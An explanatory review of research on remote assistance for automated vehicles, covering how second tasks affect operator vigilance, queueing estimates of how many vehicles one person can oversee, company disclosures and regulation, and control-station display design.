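A second task doesn't necessarily delay an operator's response to a request if the operator can still see the screen. Schrank and colleagues tested 34 people with the kind of engineering qualifications that German law requires for remote assistance. The participants assisted a simulated vehicle in three situations. When the vehicle stopped at a puddle because reflections interfered with its sensors, they had to confirm that it could continue. They also plotted a path around a parked vehicle and chose a new route when a road was closed.

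In some trials, participants also did a memory task. They heard a digit every five seconds and had to say whether it matched the previous digit (in the easier version) or the one before that (in the harder version). The table shows averages across the three situations.

| | No memory task | Easier memory task | Harder memory task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to accept the request | 7.0 s | 6.2 s | 6.1 s |
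| Time from acceptance to solution | 43.5 s | 40.6 s | 47.4 s |
| Workload (NASA-TLX, 1 to 21) | 6.5 | 8.7 | 10.3 |

Participants accepted requests slightly sooner when they had a memory task, though the difference was not significant (p = 0.063). The memory task affected how long they took to solve the problem, but the only significant difference between conditions was that they took 6.8 seconds longer with the harder version than with the easier one. They were not significantly slower with the harder version than with no memory task.

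Practice probably explains part of this pattern. Participants always did the trials without a memory task first, so they had more practice by the time they had to do both. This could have hidden some of the memory task's negative effect, and would explain why they solved problems fastest with the easier version of it. The comparison between the easier and harder versions is more reliable, because the researchers varied which one came first. It shows that a heavier mental load slowed people down once they were working on a problem, but it probably didn't delay their first response by more than about half a second.

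Schrank and colleagues explain the difference with multiple resource theory, which holds that tasks interfere most when they need the same mental resources. Accepting a request took the same single click every time, while solving the problem required participants to think and remember. Participants heard the digits, so their eyes were free to watch for the request.

The participants also knew roughly when to watch. Each trial with a memory task contained one request, which appeared after 25 seconds and stayed on the screen until the participant accepted it. A person who expects a request in the next few seconds needs little vigilance to notice it. These trials therefore can't show how well someone would notice an unexpected request after an hour of quiet monitoring, with or without another task.

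Participants rated their understanding of the traffic situation moderately lower with the harder memory task, which suggests that a second task can cause problems even when it doesn't delay the first response. The published performance measures are times, so they don't show whether this weaker understanding led to worse decisions. In remote assistance, worse decisions could matter more than a few seconds' delay, because the vehicle is already waiting safely and a wrong "go" could send it into danger.

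Schrank and colleagues expect more interference from tasks that also need the operator's eyes, or from less familiar problems. They recommend starting operators with few duties and adding others cautiously while checking the effect on safety and performance. Driving another vehicle would be a much riskier addition than talking to a passenger over an intercom. Talking might be one of the safer additions while no vehicle needs help, because the operator can keep looking at the screen.

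## Does a second task make the decline steeper, or lower detection from the start?

A second task can make detection fall faster during a watch, but some second tasks slow the fall, and in one experiment detection held steady only among people who had two tasks. A second task may also slow responses from the first few minutes. The effect seems to depend largely on what the second task is and whether people can be doing it when a signal appears. Steering looks like one of the more harmful additions on both counts.

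### Which tasks interfere with each other

Most people can follow a radio programme while driving, but not a television programme. Multiple resource theory, developed by the psychologist Christopher Wickens, explains this by proposing that people have separate supplies of attention. Tasks compete for the same supply if they use the same sense (vision or hearing), the same type of information (spatial, such as position and movement, or verbal, such as words) or the same type of response (by hand or by voice), and they interfere more with each other the more of these they share.

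Applied to a remote operator's work, the theory gives roughly this picture:

| Job | Sense | Information | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a vehicle by video | Vision | Spatial | Hands |
| Checking a map for heavy traffic | Vision | Spatial | Hands or voice |
| Checking whether a camera picture has frozen | Vision | Spatial | Hands or voice |
| Answering a spoken question | Hearing | Verbal | Voice |

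Steering uses the same sense and the same type of information as checking maps and cameras. If the operator has to report problems by pressing keys, both tasks also need the same type of response. Participants in Kalamkar and colleagues' study reported alerts by voice, which left their hands free. They still missed about twice as many alerts when they drove, partly because they couldn't look at the road and the alerts at once.

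Multiple resource theory predicts how much two tasks interfere, but not whether the interference grows over time. If steering and monitoring together need more spatial attention than a person has, detection should be lower from the first minute. The theory predicts a steeper decline only if it is combined with the resource depletion account. Two tasks that use the same resource would then deplete it sooner, while a second task that used a different resource would affect the decline less.

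### Remembering something while watching

Caggiano and Parasuraman tested this prediction in *The role of memory representation in the vigilance decrement* (2004). People watched for spatial signals for 20 minutes while also doing a memory task. Their sensitivity to the signals fell over time if the memory task was spatial, but not if it was non-spatial. This would be expected if watching for signals and doing the spatial memory task drew on the same supply of spatial attention and gradually exhausted it.

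The comparison is between two memory tasks, so it is better evidence that the type of load matters than that any added load steepens the decline. The explanation assumes that the two tasks were about equally hard. If remembering positions was harder, that alone could explain the result, without separate supplies of mental resources.

Helton and Russell found a more general effect in 2011 and 2013. Mishler and Chen's *Boring but Demanding* reports that people in these experiments watched for an occasional letter O among Ds and mirror-image Ds, with an added verbal or spatial task. Detection declined more steeply when the added task put a greater load on working memory, which holds information for a few seconds while a person uses it. In the 2013 experiment, both verbal and spatial loads impaired detection, though there were signs of extra interference when both tasks were spatial. Two tasks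 may therefore interfere even when they use different types of information, and interfere more when they use the same type.

Competition between the tasks may not be enough to make the decline larger either. Epling (2018), in *Is semantic vigilance impaired by narrative memory*, combined two verbal tasks, which should have competed with each other. Luna, Barttfeld and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive load mitigates the executive but not the arousal vigilance decrement*, cite this as a case where the second task did not make the decline larger. They also cite a 2016 experiment by Epling and colleagues in which a second task did harm vigilance, so results have been mixed even within one research group.

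Memory tasks only partly resemble remote driving. An operator who takes over one vehicle may have to remember where the others were and which one was causing trouble, but most of the work is continuous steering.

### Half an hour with a joystick

*Attention lapses and behavioural microsleeps during tracking, psychomotor vigilance, and dual tasks* (Buckley, Helton and colleagues, 2016) reports the experiment that comes closest to steering while monitoring and that also tracked performance over time. For 30 minutes, 23 people used a joystick to keep a red disk on a yellow one that moved unpredictably around a screen. At random moments, a millisecond counter appeared in the middle of the screen, and they had to stop it by pressing a button on the joystick. On the same afternoon, they also did each task alone for 30 minutes. The researchers varied the order of the three sessions and put 15-minute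 rests between them.

The counter kept running until the participant stopped it, so a distracted participant responded late rather than not at all. Buckley and colleagues counted any response slower than half a second as a lapse. The median participant had 3 lapses with the counter alone and 15 when also tracking the disk, and 21 of the 23 participants had more lapses when doing both tasks.

Lapses also increased faster in the combined task (p = 0.002), although the rates were similar for the first 15 minutes. After that, the increase slowed when people had only the counter to watch, but continued when they also had to track the disk. An experiment that stopped after 15 minutes, as each of Kalamkar and colleagues' runs did, could easily have missed the difference.

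However, counting lapses can exaggerate a difference in slope. Suppose a fairly slow response takes 380 milliseconds with the counter alone and 450 with both tasks. If fatigue adds 60 milliseconds to each, only the second exceeds the half-second limit and counts as a lapse, although both slowed by the same amount.

Average reaction times don't have this problem, but they give weaker support for a steeper decline. Responses slowed more over time in the combined task, but the difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.064). The published averages suggest that the gap grew. After the researchers' correction, it was about 13 milliseconds in the first five minutes but averaged 65 milliseconds over the whole session. With only 23 participants, the test may have been too weak to confirm a real change.

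That correction also removes some of the immediate delay caused by tracking. Before the correction, people took about 345 milliseconds to respond in the first five minutes when they did both tasks, compared with 297 for the counter alone. The researchers subtracted 34 milliseconds from every response in the combined task because they expected even a fully attentive person to respond more slowly while tracking. This makes sense for isolating lapses of attention, but steering would still delay an operator's response in practice. The experiment therefore found that tracking slowed responses from the start, and that this delay probably grew over time.

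The researchers excluded lapses that occurred while the participant was looking away from the screen, so looking away can't explain the results. At a control station with several screens, the need to look away would add to whatever caused these lapses.

Tracking also got worse over time, but by about the same amount whether people did it alone or with the counter. They seem to have prioritized tracking at the expense of the counter. Remote operators would probably prioritize steering in the same way.

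The second task did help in one way, by reducing microsleeps, in which a person's eyes close and their hand stops following the disk for up to 15 seconds. Buckley and colleagues found 51 when people only tracked the disk and 5 when they also had to watch for the counter. Two participants accounted for 32 of the 51, but the difference was still significant.

This fits the underload account, since people with too little to do were more likely to doze off. But the benefit came from adding a reaction task to steering, whereas an operator who takes over a vehicle adds steering to monitoring. The researchers identified microsleeps partly from a motionless joystick, so they couldn't count them in people who only watched for the counter. The experiment therefore can't show whether steering would keep someone bored by monitoring awake.

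### When two tasks are better than one

Luna and colleagues found the opposite pattern in an experiment of about the same length. They analysed data from 93 of the 96 people they recruited. Everyone saw the same displays for almost 33 minutes. Only the instructions differed between groups, so their workloads differed.

Most displays were a row of five arrows. One display in five had the middle arrow clearly out of line, and another one in five showed a millisecond counter instead of arrows. Two groups looked only for misplaced arrows. One pressed a key for each misplaced arrow, and the other pressed it for every normal row but not for misplaced arrows. A third group only stopped the counter, and a fourth did both jobs, using the same key for misplaced arrows and counters.

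| | One job | Both jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Misplaced arrows detected | 89–90%, falling | 94%, steady |
| Average time to stop the counter | 391 ms, slowing | 446 ms, steady |
| Counter responses slower than 600 ms | 3.8%, increasing | 5.4%, increasing |

Detection fell in the groups with one job but held steady in the group with both, which resource depletion does not easily explain. The results for the counter are more mixed. People with both jobs took longer on average to stop it but did not get slower over time, so the second job delayed responses most near the start. Very slow responses became more common at about the same rate whether people had one job or two. Luna and colleagues conclude that a moderate load protects the ability to detect particular signals, but not the basic alertness needed to react quickly.

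People with both jobs may have kept a steady detection rate because pressing the key more often kept them readier to press, rather than because they paid closer attention. They had to press for two displays out of five, compared with one out of five for people who pressed only for misplaced arrows. Sensitivity did not change significantly in any group. Detection fell in the single-job groups because people adopted a stricter criterion, and this change was not significant in the group with both jobs. That group also raised false alarms more often, at 19% compared with 13% and 15%, though this difference was not significant.

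The arrows and counters also appeared at different times, so nobody had to stop doing one task to notice the other. The setup is more like monitoring for two kinds of alert than like monitoring while driving.

In an exploratory analysis, the researchers added 40 people from an earlier experiment whose third job was to report which way the middle arrow pointed, so they often had to judge two things about the same row. They detected only 82% of misplaced arrows, and their detection declined about as steeply as that of people who only looked for misplaced arrows. The extra work apparently lowered detection without steepening its decline, but because these people came from a separate study, other differences between the groups could have contributed.

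Self-rated mental fatigue rose by 2.4 points on a nine-point scale among people who only had to look for misplaced arrows, compared with about 1.5 points among people with two or three tasks. If more work drains attention faster, we would expect the busier people to feel more tired, although fatigue ratings may also reflect boredom.

### Eight questions in 45 minutes

In a driving study by Mishler and Chen, occasional questions helped only if they were unrelated to driving. The 117 participants watched a 45-minute video of an automated drive and pressed a key when an oncoming car crossed the centre line. A car passed about every two seconds, and roughly one in 20 was dangerous.

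One group heard eight simple general-knowledge questions during the drive, such as whether January is the first month of the year. Another heard eight questions about the drive, such as whether the current speed limit was 55 mph. A control group heard none. Participants answered yes or no aloud, and no question coincided with a dangerous car.

The general-knowledge group detected 98.0% of the dangerous cars, compared with 94.5% in each of the other groups. With 68 dangerous cars in the drive, that is an average of about 1.4 misses per person instead of 3.7. Detection in the general-knowledge group fell only between the first and second quarters of the drive, while in the other groups it fell again in the third quarter. Responses slowed by almost a tenth of a second on average over the drive, with no significant difference between the groups.

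Neither set of questions made the decline steeper, which is evidence against the view that any extra work speeds up depletion. But eight short questions add very little work, and a supporter of the depletion account could reasonably reply that answering each one gives the visual system a few seconds' rest.

It is less clear why the questions about driving didn't help. Mishler and Chen suggest that the questions made people more alert but also competed for visual attention, and that the two effects cancelled out. Answering the questions can't have distracted people from the dangerous cars, because nobody had to answer one while a dangerous car was passing. But people may have kept checking the roadside between questions in case they needed to know the speed limit. The signs were on the right and the dangerous cars came from the oncoming lane, so even a question every five or six minutes could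 have kept people continually looking away from where the dangerous cars appeared.

Mishler and Chen cite other studies in which a second task helped. In one, people monitoring simulated air traffic clicked on each aircraft as it entered the airspace, and their detection no longer declined. In simulated manual driving, people drove better when they occasionally had to talk over a voice link, answer general-knowledge questions or play a word-association game. The driving studies are less relevant to remote operators because they tested the effect of adding talking to steering, rather than adding steering to watching.

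Luna and colleagues also cite Moray and Haudegond (1998) and Stearman and Durso (2016), whose results they describe in one place as showing no effect of load and in another as showing a smaller decline. They report that Stearman and Durso combined four experiments and found that detection held steady when people did two tasks but got worse when the instructions were complicated.

A shallower decline is no advantage if people start from a much lower level. Chan's (2008) master's thesis, *Benefits and Cost of Dual-Tasking in a Vigilance Task*, tested a second task meant to resemble a phone conversation. This second task clearly interfered with performance on two vigilance tasks. People who did it throughout improved over time, but only to about the level of someone whose vigilance was already low.

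### Twelve minutes of letters and steering

*An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* (Rann and Almor, 2025) reports two experiments, with 123 participants in total, that used a setup closer to the layout of a control station. Participants turned a steering wheel to keep a cursor on a target that moved from side to side on a large screen. Letters appeared one at a time on a smaller screen below it, and participants had to press a pedal for every letter except X. The smaller screen stayed blank between letters for 1, 2 or 4 seconds in the first experiment and for 1 or 4 seconds in the second.

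In most vigilance tasks, people respond to a rare event. In this one, they had to avoid pressing for the rare event, an X, which made up a fifth of the letters. Pressing for the other letters was routine, and participants did it correctly more than 98% of the time on average. Pressing for an X may have reflected haste as much as a failure to notice it.

The table shows how performance changed when people did both tasks for 11 or 12 minutes.

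| Measure | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing for ordinary letters | Steady at all rates | 1 s: rose, then fell; 4 s: steady |
| Holding back for X | 1 s and 4 s: rose, then fell; 2 s: steady | Improved, then levelled off at both rates |
| Response time | Slowed at all rates | 1 s: steady; 4 s: slowed |
| Response criterion | Steady at all rates | Became stricter overall |
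| Steering accuracy around ordinary letters | 1 s: improved; 2 s and 4 s: improved, then got worse | Got worse at both rates |

In each experiment, sensitivity followed the same pattern as withholding responses to X. Steering was less accurate overall when letters came 1 second apart, which is unsurprising because people had to look down more often.

Rann and Almor attribute the losses at the fast rate mainly to overload and the slowing at the slow rate to boredom. Where one measure held up while another got worse, their explanation is that people chose what was most worth their effort. This is all plausible, but an explanation with three parts can fit almost any set of results, and several results changed between the experiments. At the fast rate, for example, steering improved over time in the first experiment but got worse in the second. The main changes in the second experiment were an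 extra half minute of steering practice and the removal of the 2-second gap. The extra practice may have removed an early improvement that had hidden a decline. The researchers also tested many measures and used a lenient threshold (p < 0.1) for whether the gap between letters mattered, so some of the differences between rates could be due to chance.

The experiments can't show whether steering caused any of these declines. Everyone first did the letter task alone and then did both tasks, because the researchers wanted people to be well practised by the second session. They warn against drawing strong conclusions from differences between the sessions. In the first experiment, participants correctly held back for about 78% of the Xs in the first session and 71% in the second. Steering or fatigue from the earlier session could have caused the drop, while practice would have tended to improve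 scores.

The slowing of responses to letters 4 seconds apart was one of the more consistent results, but it also appeared when people did the letter task alone, so it may have little to do with steering.

### Does the kind of second task explain the conflict?

Mishler and Chen propose that the results differ because the second tasks differed. The tasks that helped were mostly brief and occasional and didn't overlap with the monitoring. Those that made the decline steeper tended to be continuous, to overlap with the monitoring and to load working memory. The table shows how well the main experiments fit this proposal.

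| Second task | Continuous? | Overlaps with signals? | Heavy memory load? | Effect over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial memory (Caggiano and Parasuraman) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sensitivity fell |
| Non-spatial memory (Caggiano and Parasuraman) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sensitivity did not fall |
| Tracking a disk (Buckley and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | No | Lapses increased faster |
| Stopping a counter (Luna and colleagues) | No, about every 20 s | No | No | Detection stopped falling |
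| General-knowledge questions (Mishler and Chen) | No, eight in 45 min | No | No | Detection fell less |
| Questions about the drive (Mishler and Chen) | No, eight in 45 min | No | No | No clear change |

The proposal's broad division fits the results, since none of the brief, separate tasks made the decline steeper, but its details fit less well. Tracking a disk requires little memory, yet lapses increased faster with it, so a steeper decline doesn't require a heavy memory load. The non-spatial memory task had all three supposedly harmful features, yet sensitivity stayed steady. Multiple resource theory explains this result better, because the memory task and the monitoring used different types of information.

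A second task can also help when it is frequent. The counter in Luna and colleagues' experiment appeared about three times a minute, far more often than Mishler and Chen's questions. Neither task ever occurred at the same time as a signal, so overlap with signals probably matters more than frequency.

Overlap between tasks may still lower detection without steepening the decline, as it seemed to do for the people doing three tasks. Chan's conversation task also lowered performance at first, but performance then improved. An immediate loss from overlapping work is easier to explain than a steeper decline and seems more dependable. A steeper decline may require a long session, tasks that use the same type of information, or both.

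Mishler and Chen based their distinction on earlier results and used it to choose their own research questions. Their experiment supports the claim that some second tasks help, but it did not include a continuous task for comparison. A continuous task also nearly always overlaps with some signals, so it will be hard to tell whether continuity or overlap harms performance until researchers vary them separately.

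### Where remote driving would fall

Driving a vehicle remotely is continuous while it lasts, uses vision and spatial information, and can coincide with an alert from any other vehicle. It resembles the harmful tasks in nearly every respect, except perhaps its demand on memory. An operator is therefore likely to miss more alerts from the moment they start driving, and still more if they drive for long enough. This is an inference from simpler tasks, since Buckley and colleagues' participants followed a disk on one screen, while a remote driver has to anticipate traffic and look between several screens.

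How much the decline matters depends on how long the operator drives. In the joystick experiment, lapses began to increase noticeably faster in the combined task only after about 15 minutes. An operator who spends two minutes moving a vehicle around an obstacle would finish long before then, so the immediate drop in detection is the main concern. Someone who drives a lorry remotely for an hour while monitoring others could have both the immediate drop and the steeper decline.

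A short period of driving might also refresh an operator who has been watching screens for half an hour, as the general-knowledge questions seemed to do. Suppose an operator drives for 10% of a shift and detection falls by 27 percentage points during that time, as it did in Kalamkar and colleagues' experiment. Detection during the other 90% would have to improve by 3 points to make up for it. Mishler and Chen's questions improved detection by 3.4 points, so the operator could conceivably catch as many alerts over the whole shift as without driving.

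That calculation is optimistic because its estimate of the benefit comes from a task that never hid a signal. An operator who has just finished driving may also need time to find out what the other vehicles have been doing. A spoken question could refresh the operator's attention just as well while they keep watching the screens.

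## How many vehicles can one person oversee?

In simulations, people have monitored five to seven automated vehicles quite well when someone else dealt with any problems. The limit is probably lower if the same person also has to deal with the problems, because several vehicles may need help at once. How many vehicles one operator can oversee at work therefore depends on how often the vehicles need help, how long helping takes, and whether they can wait safely.

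### From one vehicle to ten

In *Simultaneous Remote Monitoring of Multiple Automated Vehicles*, Shoffner and Feng (2024) had participants watch simulated vehicles for automation failures. Participants detected failures about as accurately with two vehicles as with one, but their workload was higher.

Shoffner and Feng call these results initial, and a small loss of accuracy could have gone undetected. Participants may also have kept up by working harder, which would be difficult to sustain through a long shift. And if a second vehicle doubles the number of failures from 10 to 20, an operator who still catches 90% of them misses two instead of one.

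Estimates of how many automated vehicles or robots a person can supervise range from two to 12, according to *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025). In most earlier studies, people both monitored and dealt with problems, so the estimates depended on how complex and long those problems were. To measure monitoring alone, the researchers had 24 people watch three to nine simulated vehicles in suburban streets modelled on Coventry, England. Participants only had to identify vehicles that might need manual help and pass them to another operator.

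Participants monitored best with five to seven vehicles and could temporarily handle nine without doing significantly worse. With only three, they often handed over vehicles that didn't need help. In a control room, each of these false alarms would take up another operator's time. People with three vehicles may have had time to worry whenever a vehicle hesitated, or may have wanted something to do. Giving them more vehicles is one remedy, but clearer handover rules might also work. The best number would probably be lower if the vehicles needed help more often.

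Andersson, Rizgary and colleagues (2023) gave participants both monitoring and driving tasks in *Exploring Remote Operation of Heavy Vehicles*. Fifteen employees of the truck maker Scania oversaw ten simulated trucks travelling between two freight hubs, in a session of about an hour and a half. In two of the session's five events, participants had to move to a steering wheel and drive a truck, once through a puddle that its sensors couldn't interpret and once to a loading bay.

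Several participants thought they could monitor ten trucks without difficulty as long as nothing else was happening, but they worried about several trucks having problems at once. Several also missed alarms, even though each came with a sound, and some were bored. Andersson and colleagues give no miss rates. They also asked participants to think aloud throughout, which could have distracted them or kept them alert. Unfamiliarity with the technology is unlikely to explain all of the missed alarms, because 11 of the 15 participants worked in research and development on automated or remotely operated vehicles.

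### Four requests at once

In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when up to four vehicles request help at once. The 23 participants were aged 18 to 28 and had no experience of remote operation. Using a single screen, they had two minutes to guide all the simulated vehicles through motorway roadworks. The vehicles controlled their own speed and avoided collisions, so participants were assisting rather than driving.

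Participants guided the vehicles in three ways. Path planning required the fewest inputs, because the vehicle suggested routes. The table shows the minimum number of inputs needed to get one vehicle through without changing the zoom, and how often a participant with four vehicles would have to make an input. Workload is averaged across all numbers of requests.

| Method | What the participant did | Inputs per vehicle | With four vehicles, one input every | Workload (NASA-TLX, 20-point scale) |
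|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path planning | Chose one of up to three suggested paths | 3 | 10 s | 6.1 |
| Waypoint guidance | Clicked on points, which the software joined | 7 | 4.3 s | 8.0 |
| Trajectory guidance | Drew the path by dragging the mouse | 10 | 3 s | 9.7 |

In this study, a request counted as "missed" if the participant hadn't completed it within the two minutes, even if they had noticed it immediately. Participants missed more requests when they had more vehicles to help. The increase was steepest with trajectory guidance, especially at four requests, which is unsurprising given that four vehicles need an input every three seconds.

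Colley and colleagues also measured neglected time, which is how long a stopped vehicle waited for an instruction while the participant wasn't working on its request. Neglected time rose with the number of requests. However many requests there were, it was shortest with path planning and longest with trajectory guidance. Participants could guide only one vehicle at a time, but a vehicle with a planned path could follow it while they planned a path for another. Longer suggested paths therefore gave participants more time for the other vehicles.

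Participants differed most when they had four requests. Some evidently coped much better than others, but luck may explain part of the difference because each person did each combination of method and number of requests only once. If a company based its staffing on the average operator, vehicles assigned to a slower one could wait much longer than planned.

Participants in a study by Colley and colleagues were, on average, more satisfied with one request than with two simultaneous requests. The average scores were −0.86 for one and −0.47 for two, on a scale where lower scores mean greater satisfaction. Workload also rose with each added request, from 5.5 to 7.8, 8.9 and 9.5. Colley and colleagues suggest that one to three simultaneous requests may be appropriate. They then narrow this to two because they believe that participants were more satisfied with two than with one, which the satisfaction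 scores do not support.

Eye tracking showed that participants spent only a few per cent of their viewing time on the list of requests. This did no harm in the experiment, because all the requests arrived at the start. A working operator would get new requests while guiding another vehicle, and might have other vehicles to monitor as well. Each trial was also too short to show a decline in vigilance, so the results apply to a brief surge of requests handled by people who are still fresh.

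### How long would a vehicle wait?

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can estimate how often such surges would occur. Suppose each vehicle needs help once an hour on average, and each problem takes an operator two minutes on average. These numbers are invented. With N vehicles, the share of time the operator is busy, written ρ, and the average wait before the operator starts on a request are:

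ρ = N × 2 / 60

mean wait = 2 × ρ / (1 − ρ) minutes

The second formula assumes that requests arrive at random and independently of each other, at a steady average rate, and that one operator handles them one at a time in the order they arrive. It also assumes that the time needed for each request follows an exponential distribution, so most take less than two minutes and a few take much longer.

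The last column of the table also accounts for the miss rates that Kalamkar and colleagues measured, which were 25% for people who only monitored and 51.7% for people who also drove. It is based on the assumptions that the operator has to drive every vehicle that needs help, and that alerts from the other vehicles are equally likely whether or not the operator is driving.

| Vehicles | Operator busy | Mean wait | Time with four or more requests open | Expected miss rate |
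|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 0.4 min | under 0.1% | 29% |
| 10 | 33% | 1 min | 1% | 34% |
| 20 | 67% | 4 min | 20% | 43% |
| 25 | 83% | 10 min | 48% | 47% |

Going from ten vehicles to twenty doubles the operator's work and quadruples the wait for a response. With ten, the operator is free two-thirds of the time, so most requests get an immediate response. With twenty, the operator is usually busy when a new request arrives, and other requests are often already waiting. With thirty, requests would take up all the operator's time, and under these assumptions the queue would keep growing.

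At ten vehicles, the expected miss rate is 25% for two-thirds of the time and 51.7% for the other third, which averages about 34%. This figure is only an illustration. The miss rates came from beginners who monitored four vehicles for brief, silent alerts. The calculation uses the same two rates for every fleet size, although people would probably miss more alerts from 25 vehicles than from five, even when they weren't driving. It also assumes that the operator notices every request for help and misses only other alerts.

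The waits are just as sensitive to the assumptions. If every problem took exactly two minutes, the mean waits for ten and twenty vehicles would be half as long. If a vehicle that was already waiting couldn't make another request, the mean waits would fall to about 46 seconds and 2.5 minutes. But real requests may come in clusters. If a road closure stopped four vehicles at once and each took two minutes to help, the last would wait six minutes even if the operator had been free at the start.

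Sharing a queue shortens the wait without changing the number of vehicles per operator. If two operators shared the requests from forty vehicles, each would still be busy two-thirds of the time. But the mean wait would drop from 4 minutes to 1.6, because one operator could take the next request while the other was handling a long one.

### Why a staffing ratio says little

With about 70 agents on duty, Waymo has roughly 43 vehicles per agent. How busy that keeps each agent depends on how often the vehicles need help. If each vehicle needed two minutes of help every four hours, 43 vehicles would occupy one agent 36% of the time. If each needed two minutes every hour, they would create 143% of the work one agent could do.

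The ratio also compares agents on duty with the entire fleet, including any parked or charging vehicles. The number of rides, which Waymo puts at over 400,000 a week, may be a better comparison. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work a total of 11,760 hours a week, so there are about 34 rides per agent-hour. If each request took two minutes, an agent could answer at most 30 an hour, or slightly fewer than one per ride, but the actual number could be anywhere from almost none to that limit.

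Published information doesn't settle how many vehicles one person can oversee. In February 2026 Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies (Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox) how often their vehicles needed remote assistance. All seven refused to disclose this, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). He also asked for any policies on the number of vehicles per operator. Interiano gave no number for Aurora, and May Mobility treated its answer as confidential.

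May Mobility also argued that its request rate changes constantly as the technology improves, and that comparisons would be misleading because companies measure the rate differently. Both points are reasonable, but they apply to staffing ratios too. A company might raise its ratio because its vehicles need less help or because it has decided to let them wait longer for help, and it is impossible to tell which from the ratio alone.

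The kind of help that vehicles need can also change quickly. Motional reports that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 involved steering around unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% by early 2026. These shares suggest that an average handling time measured in 2022 would be a poor basis for staffing in 2026, since the remaining problems could be much quicker or slower to solve. Without the total number of interactions, they don't show that the vehicles needed less help overall.

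### What staff can do, and what happens while a vehicle waits

Handling time also depends on whether staff give advice or drive. May Mobility, Motional and Nuro told Markey that their remote staff, like Aurora's, can't drive the vehicles. Tesla's can, at low speed. At Waymo, only the US-based Event Response Team can move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Axios reports that this team also responds to collisions, deals with the police and arranges towing. One such call could take an agent far longer than dozens of questions about a blocked lane.

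The harm caused by a long wait depends on where the vehicle is. Interiano says that if nobody answers an Aurora truck's request for help, the truck should make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. Motional's vehicles usually stop or slow right down before they request help. If staff can't solve the problem remotely, the vehicle stays where it is and the company may send someone to it. If the vehicle has stopped safely, the four-minute wait in the twenty-vehicle example would mainly delay passengers or freight. But a vehicle stopped in a traffic lane also holds up other people and could block an ambulance.

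Markey's office points out that this safeguard only works if the vehicle can reach a safe place without guidance. The vehicle also has to detect that it needs help. If it doesn't, it never enters the queue, so a short average wait doesn't show that anyone would notice the problem. For these failures, the number of vehicles a person is actually watching matters more than the number of requests they can answer.

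Quick answers can also be wrong. According to Markey's office, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, found that a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. There is no evidence that the agent was rushed or had too many requests. But a company that judged its agents only by how fast they cleared the queue could encourage such mistakes, so it would also need to check the quality of their answers.

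### Rules in Germany, the United Kingdom and California

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires each vehicle to have a "technical supervisor", a person who can deactivate it remotely and approve manoeuvres that it proposes. The vehicle must also be able to put itself into a safe state, so the supervisor doesn't have to be ready to take over the driving within seconds. The law sets no maximum number of vehicles per supervisor.

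In the United Kingdom, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for licensed operators of vehicles that travel with nobody on board responsible for the driving. The operator, normally a company, has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. This is broader than a duty to answer requests, although a company might fulfil part of it with software. The Act leaves the details to later regulations, and in 2025 the government planned to implement it fully in the second half of 2027. A glossary from the British standards body BSI (2023) defines remote monitoring as continual oversight of one or more vehicles, but this definition sets no legal limit on the number.

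California's 2018 rules for testing vehicles without a driver required a communication link that let a remote operator follow the vehicle's status and talk to its passengers. Companies also had to train their remote operators, but the rules did not specify how many vehicles each could oversee. Nuro told Markey in 2026 that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles reviews the company's California-based remote assistants and adds them to the necessary permits. Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance.

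A legal maximum number of vehicles per person would be easy to enforce, but it could be too strict for vehicles that rarely need help and too lenient for those that often do. Regulators could instead require companies to report how many requests for help they receive, how long the slowest answers take and where the vehicles wait in the meantime. Companies that also rely on staff to notice problems without a request would have to measure how many of those problems the staff miss.

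## What can displays and alerts do to reduce misses?

Designers can make a problem easier to see, signal it with a sound, or keep an alert on the screen until somebody deals with it. Few such changes have clearly reduced misses in an experiment. Some made people faster or more comfortable without measurably improving detection, and one alert seems to have made people less likely to step in when a vehicle needed help.

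### One screen instead of several

In their second experiment, Kalamkar and colleagues tried to reduce the need to look back and forth between the screens of Valeo's control station. They put the maps, battery symbols and camera pictures on a single 56-inch screen about 110 cm from the participant, enlarged the camera pictures, shrank the maps and let people adjust the height. Participants monitored vehicles, without having to drive them, at the original station, on the new screen, and in a virtual-reality headset that showed the new layout.

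Reaction times were 10.4% shorter on the new screen than at the original station. If people took about 3.3 seconds at the original station, as they had in the first experiment, the new screen saved about a third of a second. The miss rate did not change significantly (p = 0.647).

A modest improvement could still have gone unnoticed. The analysis covered 20 of the 24 participants, who each received 18 relevant alerts per layout, for a total of 360 per layout. If they missed about 21% of alerts at the original station, as people did in the first experiment, chance could shift the difference between two layouts by about 6 percentage points either way, so a real fall from 21% to 16% might not show up. The researchers also excluded three people for extreme results. At least one of the three had performed badly, so the findings may not apply to the operators who most need a better display.

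The new single-screen layout reduced the distance people had to search, but it did not make a frozen picture easier to tell from a jerky one. Six participants found camera alerts hard to detect in the new layout because all the pictures were in a row. Seven said they could focus better at the original station, which grouped maps, vehicle data and cameras separately. The new layout may have prevented some misses and caused others.

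Fifty-eight percent of participants preferred the new screen. According to the paper's introduction, it also lowered workload by about 15%, but that difference was not significant in the results (p = 0.166).

### Virtual-reality headsets

Participants in the first experiment missed about 8 percentage points more alerts in a headset than at the physical station. A headset does block out the room, which might help an operator concentrate, and its virtual screens can be rearranged freely when the operator switches from monitoring to driving. Many participants blamed the headset's weight and blurred edges, so Kalamkar and colleagues tested a lighter, sharper model in a third experiment with 24 people, who only monitored.

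Reaction times averaged 2.72 seconds on a physical screen and 2.75 seconds in the newer headset, close enough to pass an equivalence test. Miss rates did not differ significantly between the displays (p = 0.295), but they did not pass the equivalence test, so one display could still lead to somewhat fewer misses than another.

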